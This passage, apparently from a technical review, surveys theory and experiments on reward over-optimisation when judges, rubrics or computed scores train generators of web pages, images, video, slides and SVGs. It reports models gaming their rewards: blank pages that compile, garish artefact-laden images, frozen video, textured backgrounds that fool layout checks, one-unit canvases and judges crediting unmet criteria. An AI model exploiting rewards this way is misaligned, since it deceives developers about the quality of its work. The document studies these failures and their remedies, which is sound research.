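Most of these studies used outputs from models not trained on the judge's scores, so they do not show whether a judge stays accurate when its scores are used for training. If a judge overrates large headings but only one ordinary page in fifty has them, this error hardly lowers its measured agreement with people. Once training makes large headings common, the error affects a large share of the rewards.

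Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues trained their floor-plan generator using a reward model that had learned architects' preferences. They did not use the reward model for the evaluation because they reasoned that it would favour their own models. Besides using the Gemini judge, they asked ten people to compare plans for 100 buildings, who chose the trained 0.6-billion-parameter model's plan as the best in 89.3% of evaluations. This is good evidence that the plans were better than those of the general-purpose models in the comparison, but it does not measure how accurate the reward model remained during training.

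They also collected the architects' preferences over several rounds and updated the generator between rounds with supervised training and reinforcement learning, so the later comparisons included plans from models that had learned from earlier feedback. Measuring a judge's agreement with the architects in each round would show whether its accuracy falls as the generator learns.

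## What theory and simulated experiments say about maximising a proxy

The output with the highest score tends to be one the judge has overrated, even if the judge is right on average. The effect matters even with a fairly accurate judge and only 100 outputs to choose from.

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose a model writes 100 versions of the mug shop, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the version with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection, with n = 100. Let each score be the version's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

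The highest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so a judge that made no errors would pick a shop with an average quality of 2.51. Errors raise the standard deviation of the scores to √2, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to that spread, so on average each supplies half of the winning score, and the developer gets a shop with a quality of 1.77.

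In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove the general rule. For normal quality and error, both with mean 0:

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the winning score would rise to 5.61 and the expected quality would fall to 1.12.

Choosing from more versions widens the gap between score and quality, but the winner's average quality still rises. With 10,000 versions, the winner's score averages 5.45 and its quality 2.72. Independent normal errors therefore explain why the winner's quality falls short of its score, but they cannot explain over-optimisation, where quality stops improving or falls.

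### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Extreme errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, a high score can come from error rather than from better output.

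A shop with a score of 10 could be a good shop with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or an average shop with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. If quality and error are both normal, the good shop is about 70 billion times as likely. If the error instead follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, the average shop is about 20,000 times as likely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in quality.

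A KL penalty may not prevent this, because rare changes in behaviour add little to the penalty. Suppose the starting model's scores follow the same t-distribution, and a new policy behaves as before 99% of the time but produces outputs scoring above 100 the other 1%. Its average score rises by about 1.5, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08. With the coefficient of 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath, the penalty would be about 0.003. A policy that reached scores above 10,000 once in 10,000 outputs would gain the same 1.5 with a divergence of 0.002. In both cases nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes.

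This proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure. WebGen-R1's reward, for example, cannot exceed 5.2. For bounded scores, *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes a heavy tail as a high density of responses near the maximum. On a five-point visual scale, many of those responses would tie, so the score would not separate the best designs from overrated ones.

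The method of optimisation also matters. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n selection avoids the most severe failures for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, because the winning score can grow only as a power of log n. Best-of-n chooses among outputs that the model already produces, while training can make a one-in-a-million output common. However, limiting the score does not guarantee that quality improves.

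Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two language reward models. When one model scored 16,000 responses from a chat model, the scores looked roughly normal. The researchers then searched for text with an extreme score. If the chat model had produced the best text they found 1% of the time, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. This suggests that the reward models' errors are not heavy-tailed, but the tests measured rewards rather than errors and did not include a judge of images.

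### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no switch between policies raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

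A proxy can rank every individual output correctly and still give a worse model a higher average score. Suppose outputs A, B and C have true qualities of 3, 2 and 0, and a judge scores them 3, 1 and 0. A model that always writes B has an average quality of 2 and an average score of 1. A model that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both. Switching from B to the mixture raises the score and lowers the quality, so the proxy is hackable.

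Yet maximising this proxy leads to shop A, the best of the three. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem shows that a harmful change could raise the score, but not how likely training is to make that change or how much damage it would do. It also covers policies with high quality and a low score, which training is unlikely to reach.

The result also depends on which policies are available. Considering only policies with nearly the highest proxy reward does not avoid the problem. However, for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, some useful unhackable proxy exists. For example, suppose a robot can clean any of three equally valuable rooms and must make a definite choice about each. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores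 more than cleaning both other rooms, even though it is worth less.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises the proxy. This comparison is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether the trained model is worse than the model it would replace.

### Qualities the reward leaves out

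A reward that omits some qualities can do harm if those qualities compete with the rewarded ones for limited resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content recommendation service. Its designers care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100.

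Suppose each of the four qualities has a minimum of 0 and starts at 5, which uses the whole budget and gives a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement is highest when those two reach about 7.1 and the other two fall to 0. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles at a fixed point, every quality the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Under further conditions, the true total can fall below any chosen level if the minimum is low enough.

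WebGen-R1's responses are also limited to 8,192 tokens, so code for decoration leaves less room for the code that makes a shopping basket store its items. However, better coding can improve a quality the reward omits along with the ones it includes. WebGen-R1's functional success rose although its reward barely measured function. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, while real training stops much earlier.

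### How far a correlated proxy can be trusted

Laidlaw and colleagues, who require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, derive a guarantee from that correlation. If r is the correlation and both gains are in standard deviations:

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of p/q − 1 over the new policy's outputs, where p and q are an output's probabilities under the new and starting policies. If the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, the formula guarantees an improvement only while χ² is below about 2.8 when r is 0.8, or about 1.3 when r is 0.5.

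Chi-squared divergence penalises unusual outputs much more heavily than KL divergence does, because KL divergence uses the logarithm of p/q. Of the two policies with rare, enormous scores, the one that uses the exploit once in 100 outputs has a chi-squared divergence of about 91, and the one that uses it once in 10,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,100. As the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme, chi-squared divergence rises while KL divergence falls.

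Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control, in a small grid world, and in a language-model test where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. In the language-model test, the starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. Using a penalty mattered far more than which one was used, and the difference between the two penalties' scores is small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength, which a developer could not do for every output when training for a calm style.

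For a policy that acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing the situations it reaches as well as its individual choices. In the glucose simulation, slightly smaller insulin doses eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The difference between comparing situations and comparing choices could matter for an agent that builds a website over many steps, but it disappears when a model writes the whole site in one response.

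### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive because each measurement needs many new judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores served as the true objective. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. They then maximised each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model.

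With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and reward models. R rises with d at first, then falls once the growing term with b outweighs further gains. Gao and colleagues link a to the ordinary effect of noise, as in the best-of-100 calculation. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length when it no longer helps.

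With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, R for best-of-n is highest at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, where it equals a²/(4b) = 1.25. The KL divergence there is 2.5² = 6.25. Because the divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, the peak comes at about n = 1,400. At n = 60,000, the most the researchers tested, R would have fallen only to 1.16. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1).

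The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, so its fit there was a real prediction. They also found several patterns:

- Larger proxy reward models lost quality more slowly and reached higher peaks.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were hardly better than chance. Above that, more data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not.
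- A larger policy started with better responses and gained less, but peaked at almost the same divergence.
- Reinforcement learning used much more divergence than best-of-n for similar gains, so a safe limit for one method does not apply to the other.

A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given divergence. It made the policy settle earlier, much like early stopping (ending training before quality declines). Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. To stop when true quality peaks, a developer needs some way to measure it during training.

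Collecting fresh comparisons can also delay the decline. If a developer retrains the reward model k times at equal intervals of d, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra b × d × log k, assuming a and b stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly recommend updating the proxy as the outcome changes.

The declines seem to conflict with the finding that reward models' errors are not heavy-tailed, since independent errors without heavy tails should not make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In their example, a judge makes no errors on very good or very bad outputs but large random errors on average ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, extremely high scores come mostly from average outputs with large positive errors, because exceptional outputs are even rarer.

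### Newer tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic formula in the KL divergence. A quadratic formula in d fitted about as well as the curve, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for this exact equation.

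In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the simulated-judge design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The highest true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40%.

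The theory implies that the divergence budget should grow roughly with log M. A smaller budget would waste information in the comparisons, while a larger one would risk over-optimisation. The pattern persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels, although log M fitted almost as well as its square root. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

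Image generators are a more direct comparison for visual rewards. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows that, late in training, one generator added people where they did not belong and drifted towards an animated style. A KL penalty and limits on the size of updates delayed these changes, which fits the idea that a penalty acts like early stopping. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that images with unrealistic artefacts received high scores in every setting it tested, whether the reward measured appearance or consistency with the prompt.

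### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, a developer can treat disagreement between them as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models and combined their scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

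Suppose five models score one shop 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, and all score another shop 3. The first shop wins 3.4 to 3 using the mean score. It loses 1 to 3 using the lowest score, and 2.68 to 3 if the developer subtracts half the variance from the mean. The two cautious methods protect against four models overrating a shop as long as the fifth does not, but they also reject a good shop that one model underrates.

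With a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles improved the final result of best-of-n by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods still needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

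Training and running five reward models takes more compute than using one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall with a single reward model, then reduced overoptimisation by using one reward model with three scoring heads.

The models in each ensemble in Coste and colleagues' study shared their training data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Such ensembles help with accidental errors but not with shared ones. If all five models overrate large headings, the variance between their scores stays low and the error goes undetected. Models with different training data or tasks might share fewer errors, and *T2I-R1* (2025) combines several kinds of vision model partly for this reason.

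### What an execution gate changes

An execution gate removes failed builds but doesn't change the judge's scores for the working ones, so every mistake in how the judge ranks them remains.

Suppose 30 of the 100 versions of the mug shop pass, and their quality and judge errors follow the same normal distributions as before. The winning score averages 2.89, of which 1.44 is quality and 1.44 is error. If training teaches the model to build reliably and 96 versions pass, the average winning score rises to 3.53, of which 1.76 is quality and 1.76 is error. The developer gets a better shop and far fewer failures, but the winner's score also contains more error because the judge compares more working shops.

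A gate can help more if the judge's worst errors fall on broken outputs. For example, a judge might give a nearly blank error page a high score for elegant minimalism, and a gate that caught the failed page would remove that error. It would not help with a working page that the judge overrates for its large heading.

Wang and colleagues describe how a proxy can give different behaviours the same score, which puts them in the same equivalence class. A build gate separates a shop that builds from one that does not, but it can put a shop that stores its basket in the same class as one that only displays it.

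### The limits of a simulated judge

A simulated true reward lets researchers score every output, but it replaces people's judgement with one fixed model. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the difference between the labels people give and what they want. A person comparing screenshots might choose the more attractive shop and later find that its basket is broken. The large reward model never uses the shop, so its score cannot reflect the broken basket.

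Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could also hack the simulated true reward, so they did not train their language model directly on it. If the proxy and the simulated true reward share a weakness, both scores can rise while people see no improvement. Gao and colleagues likewise warn that reward models may resemble one another too closely for the results to carry over to people.

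Artificial label noise is also a poor model of differences in taste. Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, and Aouad and colleagues sampled noisy choices from a single underlying score, so more data can average out the noise. Peng and colleagues found lasting differences in taste among designers, which more comparisons would describe more precisely but not remove. For a calm mug shop, a developer would have to decide whose judgement counts before the height or position of a peak had a definite meaning.

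## Experiments in which training exploited a visual or build reward

Experiments with a simulated judge can show when quality starts to fall, but not what a model does to a page or picture to earn the extra reward. To find that out, researchers train on a real reward and also track something else, such as a second judge's scores, a measurement of the output or people's ratings.

### Applications that compile but show a blank page

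Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, trained small models to write single-file React applications from short requests. Their full reward combines four signals. A compiler checks whether the code builds and renders, and a linter flags likely mistakes without running the code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives two scores, one from reading the code and one from looking at a screenshot. To see how much of this reward they needed, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the compiler and linter signals alone.

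The share of test applications that compiled rose to about 74%, but the pages showed no matching improvement when assessed by a vision judge. The model had learned to write a skeleton with a container, a heading and a few labelled input fields, followed by unfinished attributes and repeated, meaningless words. For example, a request for a crop rotation planner produced a title and fields for the number of plots and crops before the code became incoherent. The file compiled but displayed a blank page in the browser.

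Both signals only subtract points. A failed build brings a large penalty, and the linter deducts 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning. Neither signal rewards doing what the user asked, so the safest answer is a short file with little for the linter to flag. An execution gate alone would probably not help, because a blank page can still produce a valid screenshot. The vision models that grade pages in WebGen-R1 and ReLook would presumably give a blank page a low grade.

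When the reward included the judge that reads the code, quality improved along with the compile rate. This judge gives a score from 0 to 10 for valid syntax, task completion and how attractive the page is likely to look. With the full reward, more than 90% of the same model's applications compiled, a higher rate than when only the build was rewarded.

The screenshot judge improved layout, spacing and legibility further, but training was stable and produced good pages without it. It caused problems when the researchers also used it to trace faults to individual lines of code. In that version, the judge receives the screenshot and the code in one call, scores the page and identifies up to three lines responsible for its faults. The reward penalises those lines and, less strongly, the three lines on either side of each.

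With this signal at full weight, the compile rate ended training 23.6 percentage points below its peak. Cutting the weight to a fifth reduced the drop to 10.8 points. Using two calls, so that the judge chose its score before seeing the code, reduced the drop to 2.0 points. When the judge gave only an overall score, without blaming particular lines, the drop was 5.0 points. The risk therefore came mainly from noisy blame for particular lines.

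Yang, Xiao and colleagues ran most configurations only once and used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6, a different model from the training judge but from the same company, compared the appearance of the pages, and no people rated the results. The researchers point out that the compile rate needs no judge, but the blank pages also satisfied that measure.

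*ConCAD* (2026) describes a system that turns pictures into 3D design programs. It argues, similarly, that a model rewarded only when its programs run would drift towards shapes that are easy to build, such as a plain cube. The system's reward also compares the finished shape with the target. The paper presents the drift as a reason for this design, not as a measured result.

### Bright colours and extra limbs

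Image generators show what happens when the reward does look at the output but measures only some of its qualities. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues trained a generator called Janus-Pro on four different rewards:

- HPS, a preference model trained on people's choices between images
- an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt
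- a judge trained to decide whether the image matches the prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

Each reward mainly improved its own score and scores that measure similar things. The detector and the alignment judge produced simple scenes built around a single object, and scores for human preference and aesthetics fell. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, and scores for showing the right objects fell. The measurements in that run began to collapse after about 1,200 of roughly 3,000 training steps. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colours were still unrealistic.

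All four rewards also produced structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had marked one image as containing artefacts and the other as free of them.

HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. An aesthetic scorer did so in only 42%, so it tended to score the faulty image higher. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, probably because a chair with a twisted leg is still recognisable as a chair. Training on such a reward may therefore add faults while optimising for something else.

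Hong and colleagues then built a further reward, ArtifactReward, without training a new model. They asked an existing vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts, and calculated

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If it gives 20% to "yes" and 60% to "no", the score is 0.75.

The first version of the question was a single vague sentence, which a program improved using about 200 labelled images. In each round, the program collected images that the model misjudged with the current question, had a language model explain the errors and propose new wordings, and kept the wordings that worked best. The final version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward preferred the clean image in 80% of the 202 pairs.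 If those pairs overlap with the images used to improve the question, that figure would be somewhat too high.

The next table shows GPT-4o's scores, from 0 to 1, for two sizes of the generator.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
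| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS made the larger generator's images more attractive but less realistic. It also lowered the generator's overall score, which gives most weight to matching the prompt. This fits the strict definition of reward hacking, in which the result is worse than the starting point. The smaller generator improved on both measures, despite the visible faults. It started from a much lower level, which may be why training on HPS still helped.

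Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism at both model sizes but lowered the aesthetic score, from 0.61 to 0.55 in the smaller model. The researchers regard the drop as an expected effect of less exaggerated colour. GPT-4o, the judge, may overrate bright colours, in which case people might not notice any loss. No people rated the trained generators' images on these measures, so the results do not show whether the trade-off is real or comes from a bias in GPT-4o.

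### Videos that lose their motion

A reward for video can penalise motion that people want. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, studied a reward that combines following the instruction, preserving the source video and keeping neighbouring frames consistent. A frozen video is perfectly consistent, so the consistency part favours removing motion.

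To test this, the researchers made three altered copies of each edited video. One held every second frame, another held every fourth frame, and the last was frozen. The combined reward gave an altered copy the highest score in 97% of cases. Random scores would do so in 75% of cases, because three of the four candidates are altered. Two learned video rewards did so in 80% and 76% of cases, which suggests that their overall scores barely distinguish the edited video from its altered copies. But the part of one reward meant to measure motion quality scored an altered copy highest in 98% of cases.

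In a separate test, 25 people cast 500 votes and preferred the original to the mildest alteration in 96% of them. The two learned rewards matched the majority preference in only 33% and 53% of those comparisons.

Fine-tuning the video editor UniVideo on the combined reward reduced motion by 61%, while a score for matching the prompt went up. The same reward increased motion by 19% on another model, CogVideoX-2b, so the outcome also depends on the model. Choosing the best of several finished videos caused no comparable loss of motion, which fits the theory that selection is safer than training.

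Li, Gao and colleagues then built a reward that takes the differences between consecutive frames as a separate input. They trained it to prefer original edits to copies that were slowed, frozen or shaken by shifting every frame at random. Without the shaken copies, a model might have earned reward by adding meaningless movement. Training on these comparisons alone made the reward less accurate at measuring general quality, so the researchers added a term that kept its scores consistent with the original reward's. The added term raised the new reward's rank correlation with human quality ratings from 0.40 to 0.57.

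With the new reward, motion changed little, rising by 1% on UniVideo and 9% on CogVideoX-2b. With a reward based on an external motion-measuring program, motion fell by 35% and 88% respectively, so including a measurement of motion in the reward was not enough to prevent the decline.

Other experiments found the same pattern. *GraftOOD* (2026) reports that training on a dedicated motion-quality score raised the score but made videos less dynamic. In *CoRe* (2026), a video reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 over 1,000 steps, while a separate measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78 and image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. Halfway through, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones (0.753 against 0.554). This run included a supervised training term to limit how much the generator changed. Without it, videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

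*GraftOOD* proposes showing the model external videos as examples of the motion that the reward does not encourage. *CoRe* keeps training the reward model as the generator changes, which resembles the theoretical advice to collect fresh comparisons. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) applies a similar idea to still images, and reports that its method won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics against a method with a fixed reward.

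### Loopholes in computed measures

A reward calculated with ordinary code avoids the biases of a learned judge, but it can still measure the wrong thing. *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write presentation slides as web pages, rewarding it on four computed measures of layout: a 16:9 shape, little empty space, no colliding elements and a balanced composition.

The model satisfied the measures without arranging the content better. To get the right shape, it set a minimum height and hid anything that overflowed, so it did not have to learn how much content fits on a slide. The empty-space measure detects areas where the pixels vary little, so the model added textured backgrounds that made empty areas look full.

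The researchers closed these loopholes by changing the scoring program, which now ignores those layout settings, removes background images and blurs fine textures before measuring. They avoided explicit penalties because these made the model quickly abandon any layout that risked an error. Similarly, the model in ReLook stopped asking for feedback when it lost points for bad revisions.

They also trained versions on grades that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave to pictures of the slides. The table compares judges' scores from 0 to 5 with ratings from people with experience in slide design.

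| Training reward | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.654 | 3.988 | 3.314 |
| GPT-5-mini's grades | 4.754 | 4.033 | 3.354 |
| Computed measures | 4.729 | 4.042 | 3.435 |
| Computed measures, each rescaled separately | 4.771 | 4.058 | 3.561 |

GPT-5-mini slightly preferred slides from the model trained on its own grades to slides from the model trained on the basic computed measures, while GPT-5.2 and people preferred the second model's slides. Pan and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5-mini's preference was only 0.025 points, and it scored slides from the model trained on the final version of the computed reward highest. People also rated slides from the model trained on GPT-5-mini's grades slightly above the starting model's. A simpler explanation is that the model learned little from these grades, since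 all eight slides received the same grade in about 30% of groups.

Removing the KL penalty had a much larger effect. The total reward rose from 3.35 to 3.89, and all four layout measures improved, with the share of slides that had the correct shape rising from 85% to 95%. But the model came to rely on a few conservative templates and stopped producing most of its earlier designs. The average score from GPT-5-mini, the judge, hardly changed (4.77 to 4.72), perhaps because it scored slides one at a time and so could not detect that they had all become alike. None of the four layout measures rewards variety, so the KL penalty had been the main safeguard for it.

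*Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes three exploits in a model that writes SVG, a code format for drawings:

- **Tiny canvas.** The scoring program drew each image at the size that the model declared and shrank the target to match. The model declared a canvas of one unit by one unit, which left almost no detail to compare. The researchers fixed this by always drawing at the target's size.
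- **Shrinking code.** A reward for compact code led the model to write shorter and shorter drawings until they were unusable. Giving this reward a small weight at first and raising it gradually was more stable than adding a fixed penalty for very short code.
- **Written prompts.** When the task was to draw a description, the model wrote the description into the picture as text. This raised the score from CLIP, which compares images with words. The researchers removed such text before scoring and added a larger model as a second judge.

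The finished system improved on some measures that were not part of its reward, but not all. On emoji that it had not trained on, the 7-billion-parameter model's error on a perceptual measure fell from 24.1 to 21.1 after reinforcement learning. Its score for structural similarity worsened, from 81.9 to 73.9 (higher is better).

Wang and colleagues describe generated three-dimensional objects with several front faces. Such objects can pass a judge that evaluates only flat views, because each view can look right by itself even though the whole object is wrong.

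### Whether a second signal closed the gap

| Exploit | What the reward left out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Blank application | Whether the code does what the user asked | A judge that reads the code |
| Garish colours and malformed objects | Realism and structure | A judge that looks for artefacts |
| Slowed or frozen video | Motion | A reward that sees changes between frames |
| Textured slide backgrounds | Whether varied pixels are real content | Removing backgrounds and blurring |
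| Tiny canvas | Detail lost when the image shrinks | A fixed drawing size |
| Prompt written into the picture | Whether the picture depicts the prompt | Removing the text and adding a judge |

A faulty measurement is the easiest problem to fix, because a developer who notices the exploit can change the scoring code. It is harder to fix a reward that fails to measure an important quality. Adding a second signal helped when it measured what the first had left out, as the code-reading judge did. Combining HPS with an object detector did not fix malformed limbs, because neither could reliably detect them.

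A new signal can also create the opposite problem. According to *RefineSVG* (2026), a model trained to copy pictures tended to add redundant shapes, which made the code longer without improving the image, so the system also rewards short code. The vector-graphics model whose drawings shrank until they were useless was trained with the same kind of reward. ArtifactReward ranked the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so longer or stronger training might teach a model to produce the faults that ArtifactReward misses.

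Much of this evidence comes from automated evaluation. Claude models judged the React applications, GPT-4o scored the trained image generators, and a motion-measuring program detected the loss of movement in the fine-tuned videos. People labelled the artefacts in the image pairs and voted on the artificially slowed videos. Their judgements confirm that the rewards were sometimes wrong, but they don't show how much worse the trained models' outputs looked to people.

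The slide study did include human ratings of outputs after training. GPT-5.2's scores for individual slides had a rank correlation of only about 0.22 with people's, which is too weak to show whether a small gain in reward is an improvement or an exploit. Human ratings therefore matter for small gains, though they are not needed to recognise a blank page.

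## Experiments with written criteria as the reward

Developers can use a rubric instead of adding one signal at a time. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the output meets. Most experiments with rubrics train models to answer questions in fields such as medicine, but some now cover images and web pages.

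### From a vague judgement to a checklist

A judge that has to say whether the mug shop is "good" must decide for itself what that means. A rubric gives it narrower statements to check:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Every mug has a photograph and a price | 5 |
| The product page has a basket and a checkout button | 5 |
| The page uses muted colours and plenty of white space | 4 |
| The text explains how the mugs are made | 3 |
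| The page contains placeholder text | −3 |

The negative weight marks a fault. One common formula, ignoring the minus signs, is

reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights

The weights add up to 20. A shop that meets everything except the fourth criterion scores 17/20, or 0.85. A blank page scores 3/20 because it contains no placeholder text, so a rubric like this still needs an execution gate.

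In *RubricRL*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini write ten yes-or-no criteria for each image prompt and averaged the results with equal weights. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers answers to questions about images, labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a numerical weight.

The main advantage of written criteria is that people can read and correct them. If a preference model gives an output 0.6, nobody can tell why, but a rubric shows which criteria the output failed. Developers can also repair a faulty criterion without collecting new human comparisons. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) automates these repairs for generated interfaces. An auditing program analyses the judge's mistakes, rewrites the scoring rules and rescores the same interfaces, so any change in the scores comes from the new rules.

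But a poor shop can score full marks. Suppose its pale grey text is hard to read on cream, six paragraphs about clay come before the first mug, every mug has the same photograph, and the basket loses its contents. The shop still meets all four good criteria and contains no placeholder text.

In this case the judge has applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric is incomplete. A verifier error occurs when the judge misapplies the rubric, for example by seeing the word "handmade" and deciding that the text explains how the mugs are made. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a Scale AI study designed to separate these two failures.

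### When the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet

The study, published in May 2026, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The other training settings were identical.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

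| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge that agrees with the panel on 83% of ordinary verdicts can therefore be wrong about most of the new credits it gives during training. Part of the rise may occur because the model first learns the criteria it can genuinely meet, which would leave more errors among the later credits even if the judge has not become less accurate.

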